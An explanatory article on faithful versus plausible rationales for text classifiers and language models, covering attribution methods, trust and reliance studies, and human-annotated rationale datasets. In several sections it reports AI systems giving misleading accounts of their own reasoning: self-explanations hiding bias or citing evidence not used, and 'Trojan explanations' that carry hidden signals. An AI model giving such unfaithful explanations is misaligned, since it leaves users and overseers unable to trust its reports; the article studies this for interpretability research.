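# Faithful and plausible rationales and their effect on human trust in text models

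## What faithful and plausible rationales are

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so are programs that sort customer reviews into positive and negative. Developers build a classifier by feeding it thousands of texts that people have labelled and adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. For a new text, it returns a probability for each category, say 95% negative and 5% positive, and the most probable category is its prediction.

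Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of these adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell the reason for a prediction just by reading them. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to attach a reason to the prediction. One common form is the *rationale*, a part of the input text given as the stated reason for a decision. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) gives "great movie" as a typical rationale for calling a film review positive. When an interface colours or marks those words, the result is a *highlight*. People can also mark the words that led them to a label, and these marks are *human rationales*.

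A rationale can look right to readers but misidentify what the model relied on. Suppose a classifier rates the invented film review "A dull story and a wasted cast, now on DVD" as negative because it contains "DVD", a word that appeared mostly in negative reviews in the training data. Most readers would agree with the rating but assume that "dull" and "wasted" were the reason. The same classifier would probably also mark down "A masterpiece, at last on DVD".

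*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that used such a shortcut. It sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. The accuracy figure alone would have given no reason for suspicion, but one of the words the classifier relied on was "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism group.

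### Where rationales come from

One way to get a rationale is to build the selection of words into the model. The system that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* has two parts. A *generator* takes the whole text and selects some of its words, and an *encoder* receives only the selected words and makes the prediction. Nobody tells the system which words to pick. Training minimises a cost instead:

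cost = (squared prediction error) + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The error term pushes the generator to select words that are enough for a correct prediction. The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favours whole phrases over scattered words. For a beer review with five stars for appearance, the ideal selection is "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". In a test on beer reviews, 96% of the words the system selected for appearance were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance.

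This design guarantees that the encoder cannot use words it never received. But the generator reads the whole text, and nothing in the cost formula would stop it from responding to "DVD" and passing on "dull", from which the encoder would then predict "negative". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, advise researchers to treat any model's built-in interpretability as a claim that needs testing.

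Many classifiers have no selection step, so researchers work out a rationale after the prediction. *Feature attribution* methods score each word for its contribution to the output, and the top-scoring words become the rationale. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records how much the prediction changes. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of the review, each missing several words. It runs the classifier on each copy and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple formula in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, using few enough words for a person to take in. Those amounts are the scores. The classifier would rate copies of the invented review without "DVD" much less negative than copies with it, so "DVD" would score highest. The formula applies only to texts close to the original, and if the classifier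 responds to combinations of words even in those texts, a faithful formula of this kind may not exist.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the network's own mathematics. A gradient measures how much the output would change after a tiny change in one input. Taken at the review itself it can mislead, because the output may have levelled off: if the classifier is already certain, nudging the decisive word makes no difference. The method therefore starts from a neutral baseline, which for text can be an input with every word's numerical representation set to zero. It moves from there to the real review in a straight line and accumulates the gradients on the way. The score for input number i is

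(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the network's output, x the review, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the review. Several numbers represent each word, and the word's score is the sum over them. All the scores together equal F(x) − F(x′). If the DVD classifier put the baseline at 50% negative and the review at 95%, the words would divide 45 percentage points among themselves, and "DVD" might take 40.

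Attention weights seemed an easier source of explanations, since many networks already compute them. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight and mixes the words' representations in those proportions, but the most heavily weighted words are not necessarily the reason for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined a negative film review in which "waste" received the most weight. They then constructed different weights that favored "was", and the prediction stayed essentially the same, so a heavy weight does not establish which word was responsible. Across a large collection of film reviews, they also compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The rankings matched only loosely, at 0.37, for a recurrent network, which processes words in order, and at about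 0.65 for a simpler network that averages them. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results do not rule out attention as an explanation, and offered four tests for when it can serve as one.

One can ask a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to explain its own answer, and the response is called a *self-explanation*. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify film reviews and, either before or after classifying each one, score every word between −1 and 1 or list the most important words. The model produces a self-explanation as it does any other text, by generating probable next words, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that nothing in this procedure guarantees that the explanation is the real reason for the answer.

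Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked two sizes of an open language model, Tulu 2, to judge the sentiment of short texts and name the single most important word. Blanking out that word changed the prediction in only 12% of cases for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Often, no single word was decisive. When the researchers tried blanking out every word in turn, they found one that changed the prediction in only 30 to 34% of cases. The models therefore named a decisive word in less than half of the cases where one existed.

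### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these methods produce highlights that look alike. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that separate good highlights from bad ones. *Faithfulness*, which some studies call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people.

A highlight can be faithful or plausible without being both, because faithfulness depends on how the highlight relates to the model, while plausibility depends on how it relates to a reader. A programmer could make very plausible highlights for film reviews by colouring every word on a list of insults and compliments, without running the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg give a more realistic case, in which a separate component learns from explanations people have written and then writes similar ones for the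 classifier's decisions. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the classifier did. Conversely, a classifier may use words in ways no human reader would think of, and an accurate account of that will look odd.

The two properties also call for different measurements. Researchers test faithfulness on the model alone, most often by measuring *sufficiency* and *comprehensiveness*. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it gets only the rationale, and comprehensiveness is the drop when it gets everything except the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of such tests, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For plausibility, researchers either ask people to rate highlights or compare the highlights with human rationales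 from annotated datasets. These two methods can give different results, because a reader may find a highlight convincing even though she would have marked other words. A separate term, *alignment with intuition*, is therefore useful for the agreement between the highlighted words and those the reader would have chosen.

The DVD review can illustrate all four combinations, for a reader who thinks that a film's release on disc has no bearing on its quality:

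| Words the model relies on | Words in the highlight | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DVD" | "dull", "wasted" | No | Yes |
| "DVD" | "DVD" | Yes | No |
| "DVD" | "now", "on" | No | No |
| "dull", "wasted" | "dull", "wasted" | Yes | Yes |

As long as the classifier relies on "DVD", no highlight for this review can be both faithful and plausible, and a developer who makes the highlights more plausible without changing the classifier makes them unfaithful. Resck and colleagues train the classifier on human rationales so that it comes to rely on words people consider relevant, and they leave the attribution method unchanged. As the table also shows, a reader who sees "dull" and "wasted" highlighted cannot tell whether the classifier uses the shortcut.

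Calling a rationale either faithful or unfaithful is a simplification. A rationale short enough to read leaves out most of what a network computed, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful one. They call for a graded measure of faithfulness, so that researchers could say, for example, that a method is faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

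### Trust and reliance

Faithfulness and plausibility describe the explanation. Studies of how an explanation affects its reader use several other terms that are easy to confuse. *Trust* is a person's belief that the model will perform well, and *reliance* is acting on the model's output.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants reported after each problem how helpful they thought the AI was. Reliance is behaviour, and experimenters measure it by recording decisions. Typically a participant answers alone, sees the model's answer, and then answers again, so the experimenter can distinguish people who followed the model from people who already agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them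 used a sequential procedure like this.

*Over-reliance* is following the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting its advice when it is right. To measure both, experimenters must know the correct answers and include cases where the model errs. The simplest measure of over-reliance is the share of those errors that participants accept.

*Trust in automation* (2004), a review of earlier work on automated systems, describes trust as guiding reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. But asking people about their trust is a poor substitute for recording their decisions. As Raees and Papangelis note, people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and they may greatly trust one that merely agrees with them. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trust in a single prediction from trust in a model. In the DVD review, for example, a reader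 would be right to trust the classifier's verdict on that film but not to trust the classifier with other reviews.

More trust is therefore not always better. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust *warranted* when the model's actual ability causes it. Its counterexample is trust based on a polished interface. Such trust is often correct, because well-funded systems tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but it would persist if someone swapped in a worse model. This suggests measuring trust before and after making the model better or worse. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. Suppose readers trust the DVD classifier because they see "dull" and "wasted" in colour. If their trust stays the same when a better classifier with the same highlights replaces it, the highlights caused that trust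 regardless of the classifier's ability, as a polished interface would.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues also describe when an explanation of a model's reasoning can lead to warranted trust. The user has to understand how the model actually reached its decision, and that process has to match the user's idea of sound reasoning. For highlights, this means they must be both faithful and plausible. A faithful highlight on "DVD" should produce warranted distrust.

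They add that trust exists only where the person has something to lose, a condition that many studies of highlights struggle to meet. Asking participants whether they trust a model on a trivial task that they could do just as well themselves does not measure trust. They also judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in a widely used benchmark for explanations of text models involved enough effort and risk for a question about trust to mean much.

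### Two questions about readers

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case of all. Their argument is about what could happen, and it doesn't show whether plausible but unfaithful highlights raise trust in real readers. Readers might gain confidence from seeing "dull" and "wasted" in colour, or they might have agreed with the model's verdict anyway and barely look at the colours.

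A reader who sees "DVD" marked as the reason for a verdict has learned something true about the classifier, even though the highlight contradicts her own judgement. The sensible response would be to trust the classifier less but still accept the verdict. She might also reject a correct verdict because the reason is bad, or convince herself that the reason is good, since many films that go straight to disc are in fact poor.

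Both questions are about readers, so researchers cannot answer them by testing models alone. Ratings show what people think of a highlight, which may differ from how they use it. To isolate the effect of faithfulness on trust or reliance, an experimenter has to vary only how faithful the highlights are.

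## Arguments about when a convincing rationale misleads

Warnings about plausible rationales are based on the fact that readers cannot tell from a highlight whether it is faithful. Someone who accepts a convincing but unfaithful highlight has therefore not been careless, and reading it more closely would not have helped.

### Judging faithfulness by eye

Only someone who already understood the model could recognise a faithful explanation. Everyone else can only compare the highlighted text with their own idea of a good reason, so their judgments measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg add that, for the same reason, nobody can label explanations as faithful or unfaithful for a program to learn from.

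Readers also cannot tell a bad explanation from a bad model by inspection. If a highlight marks "DVD" in a film review, either the classifier relies on that word or the attribution method has wrongly picked it out, and the highlight looks the same in both cases. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, relays a warning that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests the model's accuracy rather than the explanation's faithfulness.

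Readers' success at a task is also a poor test of whether a rationale is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers would find the content words more convincing and make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to what the model computed.

Readers may not notice that anything is missing. *Sensible AI* (2022) draws on Karl Weick's argument that people making sense of events look for a good story and seldom go on to find the accurate one. Its example is a radiologist using a model that relies on a spurious correlation. The heat map over the scan might reveal the problem, but a radiologist who already has a plausible reading of the map may not examine it further.

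### Language models that sound convincing

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the training of language models favours plausible explanations. A model first learns to continue trillions of words of human writing, so its explanations resemble those people give. Developers then adjust it using human ratings of its responses. The raters can judge whether an explanation is coherent but not whether it describes the model accurately, so their ratings reward plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues add that most evaluations of self-explanations also test plausibility.

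An invented medical case illustrates the danger. A language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician recognises these as medically relevant and accepts the prediction without further checks. In fact, the model relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment. A faithful explanation would have looked absurd and given the physician reason to reject the prediction.

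*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) found similar faults in real explanations. Matton used a second language model to change particular concepts in questions, estimated how much each concept affected the answers, and compared these estimates with the concepts that the explanations cited. On a test of social bias, some explanations hid the bias's influence on the answers. On medical questions, some misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer.

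Many models also generate a long passage of apparent reasoning before they answer. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare this text to notes on a whiteboard by someone whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word each time. The notes let the person continue the work, but they need not record every step, and an onlooker may misunderstand them. Levy and colleagues warn that text resembling careful deliberation can increase trust without justifying it.

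These arguments do not show that plausibility and faithfulness must conflict. Agarwal and colleagues say only that training on human ratings could work against faithfulness. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared attribution methods on several language tasks and concluded that developers may be able to improve both properties together. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), plausibility and faithfulness scores rose together, though the authors urge caution because the sample was small. Both studies used a version of GPT-4 in place of human judges, either to write the reference explanations or to score plausibility, so the results may not hold for human readers.

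### Social attribution

Even a faithful highlight can mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) begins with how people explain each other's behaviour. "She drank the water because she was thirsty" gives a cause and also attributes a state of mind to the drinker. People do the same with things that have no mind. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. This habit is called *social attribution*, and it leads readers to treat highlighted words as if a person had marked them.

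A person might highlight words in a text for two purposes. She might pick out the important parts and then base her decision only on them, so that the highlight is a summary. Or she might decide first and then highlight the evidence that supports her decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the generator-and-encoder systems described earlier don't guarantee that a highlight serves either purpose.

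The main example is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the system wrongly classifies it as negative because "Iran" appeared mostly in negative reviews in the training data. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the result to positive. But the developers trained the generator to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. The generator therefore responds to "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the encoder. By the usual standard this highlight is faithful, because the encoder received nothing else. A reader would conclude that the system had made an innocent mistake about "disappointed" and would never learn that "Iran" had affected the result.

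The selected words can also carry a signal unrelated to their meaning. A generator could select words near the beginning of a text for one label and near the end for another, and the encoder could then infer the label from their position. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *Trojan explanation*. To test for such signals, they trained a separate program on only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, it predicted the verdict of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's system 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The system's design allowed the encoder to use this information, though it may not have done so.

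Jacovi and Goldberg object to making highlights more plausible because readers want to understand a decision, not be persuaded of it. They argue that a system trained to persuade will also produce convincing rationales for its wrong answers. They compare this to lying and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. Resck and colleagues reply that the concern is smaller if the explanations stay faithful, so their training changes the classifier and not the attribution method. Their reasoning assumes a perfectly faithful attribution method. They concede that no such method is apparent, but judge from their experiments that existing ones are good enough.

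### What a match is worth

A calculation with invented numbers can show how a plausible highlight distorts a reader's confidence. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time, and call it a match when a highlight marks the words the reader would have chosen. With faithful highlights, she sees a match in 80% of the cases where the classifier is right and 40% of the cases where it is wrong. After a match, the probability that the classifier is right is

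(0.80 × 0.75) / (0.80 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25) = 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 86%

After a mismatch it is 50%. Now suppose a developer tunes the highlights, without changing the classifier, so that they match 90% of the time whether the classifier is right or wrong. For 1,000 texts, the results are:

| Highlight | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, match | 600 | 100 | 86% |
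| Faithful, mismatch | 150 | 150 | 50% |
| Tuned, match | 675 | 225 | 75% |
| Tuned, mismatch | 75 | 25 | 75% |

A match with a tuned highlight tells the reader nothing about whether the classifier is right, so her confidence should stay at 75%. If she still believes the highlights are faithful, her confidence will rise to 86%. She will then expect about 129 errors among the 900 matches, when there are actually 225. She will also be too suspicious after a mismatch, giving the classifier even odds although it is right three times in four. Her average confidence over all the texts rises from 75% to 82%, although the classifier has not improved. If she double-checks only the mismatches, she will examine 150 of the 250 errors with faithful highlights, but only 25 with tuned ones.

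The calculation assumes that the reader knows the classifier's accuracy and the match rates for faithful highlights, and that she has no opinion of her own about the correct label. The last assumption is unrealistic for a short film review, where she can read the text, but more reasonable for a long document in an unfamiliar field.

It also assumes that faithful highlights match more often when the classifier is right, which need not be true. A classifier might always rely on sensible words and go wrong only on sarcasm. Its faithful highlights might then match equally often in right and wrong cases, in which case they would be no more useful for spotting errors than the tuned ones. Conversely, the imaginary system that colours punctuation whenever the model is wrong is unfaithful but would expose every error. Justified confidence depends on the difference between the match rates in right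 and wrong cases, and faithfulness helps only where it produces such a difference. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues make a related point about a model that does no better than chance overall but is right more often for some groups of people. An explanation that reveals this pattern gives users grounds to trust the model on those groups, even though its accuracy has not changed.

Some evidence suggests that people compare explanations with their own. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, asked participants to guess how an AI had classified 89 images. Some saw only the image, and others also saw a heat map of the regions that had most influenced the AI. Separate participants outlined the regions they considered important for each possible label. The researchers assumed that people expect the AI to classify as they would, and revise that expectation according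 to how closely the map resembles what they would have drawn. A formula based on the drawings and the guesses made without maps predicted the guesses made with maps well, with a rank correlation of 0.86. However, the participants were guessing the AI's answer, not judging whether it was correct.

Some real explanations have match rates that resemble the faithful rows of the table. Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *ZARA*, had people judge whether a language model's written explanations justified its answers on four tasks. Plausible explanations accompanied correct answers much more often than implausible ones did. In one of the exceptions, the correct answer was "bed", but the model chose "couch" and explained that people relax on couches. The judges could see the answers, so they may have marked some explanations down because they knew the answer was wrong. *REFER* (2023), which trains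 a system on human highlights, comes closer to the tuned rows. When the system predicted the wrong label, its highlights still scored fairly high for plausibility but low for faithfulness.

### Rationales as evidence to check

A rationale can be useful even to a reader who assumes nothing about how it was produced. A reader who sees "dull" and "wasted" highlighted in a long review can read the sentences around them and decide for herself whether the review is negative. Agarwal and colleagues accept that plausibility is enough for some purposes. A language model may have memorised that 5! is 120, but a student learns more from seeing it worked out as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.

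*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) found that end users wanted explanations they could use in practice and never said they wanted to understand the algorithm. One of its experts still warned that a false explanation could be "more fatal" in critical medical applications. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) think written rationales can help users check a model's output for misinformation, but warn that maps of important words could mislead critics into trusting a system that does not deserve it.

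Checking only the highlighted words can mislead a reader, because the words left out may support the opposite verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg show a long, mixed review of a book holder in which only the word "nice" is highlighted. That word supports a positive verdict, but the reviewer also says that the holder is too expensive and that its clamps tend to fall off.

Their alternative design uses highlights only as evidence. The model classifies the full text first. A selector then looks for words that produce the same label when the model receives only them, and a last step verifies that they do. Readers can also ask why the model preferred one label to another. For example, a model put a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones under science and technology. It would have classified the story correctly without the headline, and any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users"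 was enough to cause the error. However, the verification doesn't show which words had the most influence in the full text. "Dull" alone might be enough for the DVD classifier to label a review negative, and would pass the verification, even if "DVD" had more influence in the full review.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of checkable evidence to self-explanations in general, which they consider highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially very useful. They doubt that existing tests can establish whether a language model's explanation is faithful, and want researchers to also study *actionability*, which is how much an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act effectively. They treat a self-explanation as an argument for people to examine. For example, a medical model could present the evidence for and against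 each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Several models could offer competing arguments, and a model could rewrite a faithful but technical explanation in plain language, with safeguards against invented claims.

The paper concedes that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and it describes actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute. Despite the apparent conflict, this is largely compatible with its proposal to treat explanations as arguments, whatever the model computed, because the need for faithfulness depends on what the action relies on. A doctor who looks up a blood test that the model cited, and finds it abnormal, is acting on the test result. But if the doctor accepts the diagnosis because the model supposedly used that test, the decision relies on a claim about the model, which has to be true. A developer who decides from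 highlights that a classifier is ready for use in other hospitals also relies on such a claim.

Such claims are hard to verify. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. Checking the cited evidence also takes expertise. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary in an explanation may convince a lay reader where a doctor would recognise flawed reasoning.

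### Predictions for experiments

If readers treat highlights as the model's reasons and cannot tell whether they are faithful, then replacing faithful highlights with equally plausible unfaithful ones should leave trust unchanged. If plausible highlights then no longer indicate that an answer is correct, readers should accept more of the model's errors, and an experiment that measured only trust would miss this harm.

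Tuning highlights to match readers' expectations more often should raise their confidence in the model, even when it is no more accurate. The effect should be greatest on texts that readers find hard to judge. It should fade if readers learn after each case whether the model was right, because they can then discover that a match is weak evidence of a correct answer. Highlights that differ from those a reader would choose should lower her confidence, but this will improve her decisions only if such mismatches are more common when the model is wrong.

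Readers who treat highlights as evidence to be checked should decide faster or more accurately than readers without highlights, and reject the model's wrong answers at least as often. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments that compare accuracy, time, workload and how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy, with and without explanations. If readers decided faster with highlights but accepted more errors, that would suggest they were following the highlights without checking them.

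## Datasets of rationales marked by people

To find out how often a model's rationales match readers' expectations, researchers pay annotators to mark the words that justify a label, then measure how much the rationales overlap with the marked words. Surveys such as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) still present this overlap as a measure of plausibility.

### How people mark rationales

Marking rationales began as a way to train better classifiers. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, reasoned that a marked phrase gives a program a hint about the reason for a label, which the label alone does not. They made copies of film reviews with a marked phrase deleted and trained a classifier to be less certain about the copies than about the originals. With their largest training set, this raised accuracy from 88.5%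 to 92.2%.

The data consisted of 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Annotators had to mark the passages that gave the strongest reasons to see the film in a positive review, or to avoid it in a negative one. The marked passages had to support the verdict convincingly, but annotators were not to go back over a paragraph looking for more. One of the researchers, who already knew the labels, marked 1,800 reviews and averaged 8.55 phrases per review.

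Four people also marked a smaller shared sample. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 92 to 97% of the reviews, but the number of phrases they marked ranged from about 5 to 11 per review. The most thorough annotator marked at least part of 80% of the least thorough one's phrases, while the least thorough marked at least part of only 40% of the most thorough one's. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive verdict, and another marked part of it as a reason for a negative one.

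DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put these reviews and six other datasets into one format, so that researchers could test the same methods on all of them. The texts range from pairs of short sentences to medical articles of almost 5,000 words. For most of the datasets, DeYoung and colleagues report how well people agreed on which words to mark, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

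Here pₒ is the share of words on which two sets of marks agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa needs to correct for chance agreement because people leave most words unmarked, so even random marks would agree on many words. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Dataset | Task | Examples (approx.) | Kappa for marked words |
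|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Decide whether a review is positive or negative | 2,000 | 0.71 |
| Evidence Inference | Decide whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome in a medical trial | 9,900 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 10,700 | 0.62 |
| FEVER | Decide whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,000 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Decide whether an answer to a question about a text is true | 32,000 | 0.73 |
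| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 10,900 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 569,000 | 0.74 |

DeYoung and colleagues describe the agreement between annotators as substantial or better, but some of the figures are probably too high. For Movie Reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own marks. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

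The rules for marking also differ between datasets. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark words in both sentences if the sentences contradicted each other, but only in the second if the label was "neutral". CoS-E's annotators highlighted the words in the question that justified the answer. A MultiRC rationale consists of the two to four sentences needed to answer the question, and a FEVER rationale is one continuous passage that may leave out other evidence. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in parts of the other three datasets. Four of these people were medical professionals, who spent about half an hour on each trial report. In the film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues' marks cover 7 to 9% of the text, while the exhaustive marks cover 19% of the text in the 50 reviews for which DeYoung and colleagues give a figure.

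Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected rationales for a more contentious task in *HateXplain*. Three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal. If most chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers highlighted words or phrases that could justify that label. They marked about 5.5 words per post, and posts averaged 23 words. Posts labelled normal have no rationales.

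Papers differ on the dataset's agreement score and what it measures. Mathew and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, of 0.46 when describing how workers labelled the posts. *Learning to Explain* (2026) cites this figure as agreement on the marked words. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives separate figures of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the marks.

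Some of the labels are doubtful. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts that a classifier had apparently got wrong, and judged 335 of them to be problematic cases, such as posts labelled "normal" that contain derogatory language about a group. If a label is wrong, the marked words support a wrong answer, but they still count as the correct rationale in a benchmark.

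Annotators often justify a label that someone else chose. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the person who had labelled a post to mark the rationale in it, and according to *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), e-SNLI's annotators worked from an existing majority label. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, call this the typical procedure and warn that people are prone to error when they explain others' choices. A human rationale may therefore justify a given answer without showing how anyone reached it.

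### Scoring the overlap

The simplest score is *token F1*, where a token is a word or part of a word. Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, and recall is the share of the annotator's words that the highlight includes. The score combines them:

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the invented review "A dull story and a wasted cast, now on DVD", one annotator might mark only "dull" and "wasted", while another marks the phrases "dull story" and "wasted cast". A highlight on "dull", "wasted" and "DVD" has a precision of 2/3 against either annotator. Its recall is 2/2 against the first and 2/4 against the second, giving token F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.57.

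| Highlight | Token F1, annotator who marks single words | Token F1, annotator who marks phrases |
|---|---|---|
| "dull", "wasted" | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| "dull", "wasted", "DVD" | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| "DVD" | 0 | 0 |

If the classifier relies only on "DVD", the faithful highlight scores zero, and a highlight that omits "DVD" scores highest. The formula does not depend on the classifier, so the scores would be the same for any other model.

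*Intersection-over-union* (IOU) divides the number of words in both the highlight and the annotator's marks by the number in at least one of them. For the three-word highlight, it is 2/3 against the first annotator and 2/5 against the second. *IOU F1* applies a threshold, usually 0.5, to decide whether the two match, so the highlight would match the first annotator's marks but not the second's. Jakobsen and colleagues report the share of texts that match. DeYoung and colleagues apply the threshold to each marked passage and then calculate an F1 score from the matches.

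Both scores require a set of selected words, but attribution methods give every word a number. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) needs no cut-off. It measures precision and recall for the top-scoring word alone, then again as each of the other words is added in order of score. Suppose a method ranks "DVD" first, "dull" second and "wasted" third, and the annotator marked "dull" and "wasted". Precision is 1/2 when recall reaches 1/2, and 2/3 when recall reaches 1. Summed in steps, the area is 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.58. If the method had ranked "DVD" third, the area would have been 1.

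An AUPRC is hard to interpret without a baseline. On CoS-E, DeYoung and colleagues obtained 0.61 for attention weights and 0.54 for LIME, but a random ordering of the words scored 0.59. Closer agreement with people also does not necessarily mean a better classifier. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues trained a version of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola's system with and without human rationales. The human rationales raised its token F1 from 0.38 to 0.69, but raised its label prediction score only from 0.90 to 0.92.

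### Feeding the marked words to a model

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) measures the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales on six datasets, four of them from ERASER. It calculates these two measures of faithfulness using the words people had marked in place of a model's own rationale. One might expect human rationales to score well if they were a reliable standard for judging models' explanations.

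The human rationales often did poorly, and the results depended heavily on the model. RoBERTa, a neural network, was generally the most accurate of the four models, but in five of the six datasets it lost more confidence than simpler models when given only the marked words.

The causes vary from case to case. For a claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the human rationale left out the album's title, and the model lost almost all its confidence without the title. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator had marked only one, so deleting that one made almost no difference. Sometimes the annotator was right. "Sits" and "laying" are enough to show that two sentences about a man on a couch contradict each other, but the model had not learned this.

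A fourth problem is in the test itself. When a comment contains no personal attack, annotators have nothing to mark. The model's default answer was "no attack", which it gave even for a blank text, so an empty rationale appeared to be almost perfect. Carton and colleagues correct for such defaults by comparing the rationale with a blank text:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop with only the rationale) / (drop with no text)

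Suppose the DVD classifier is 95% confident that the review is negative when given the full text, 55% confident when given only "dull" and "wasted", and 50% confident when given no text. Its confidence drops by 40 percentage points with only the two words and by 45 with no text, so the score is 1 − 40/45 ≈ 0.11, where 1 is best. The two words persuade readers, but on their own they raise this classifier's confidence by only 5 percentage points.

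Human rationales that score poorly can still contain what a model needs for the task, even when a model trained on full texts relies on something else. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was less confident with only the rationales than with the full texts, but it answered more accurately. After Carton and colleagues retrained it on rationales alone, it did better on three of the six datasets than a model trained and tested on full texts.

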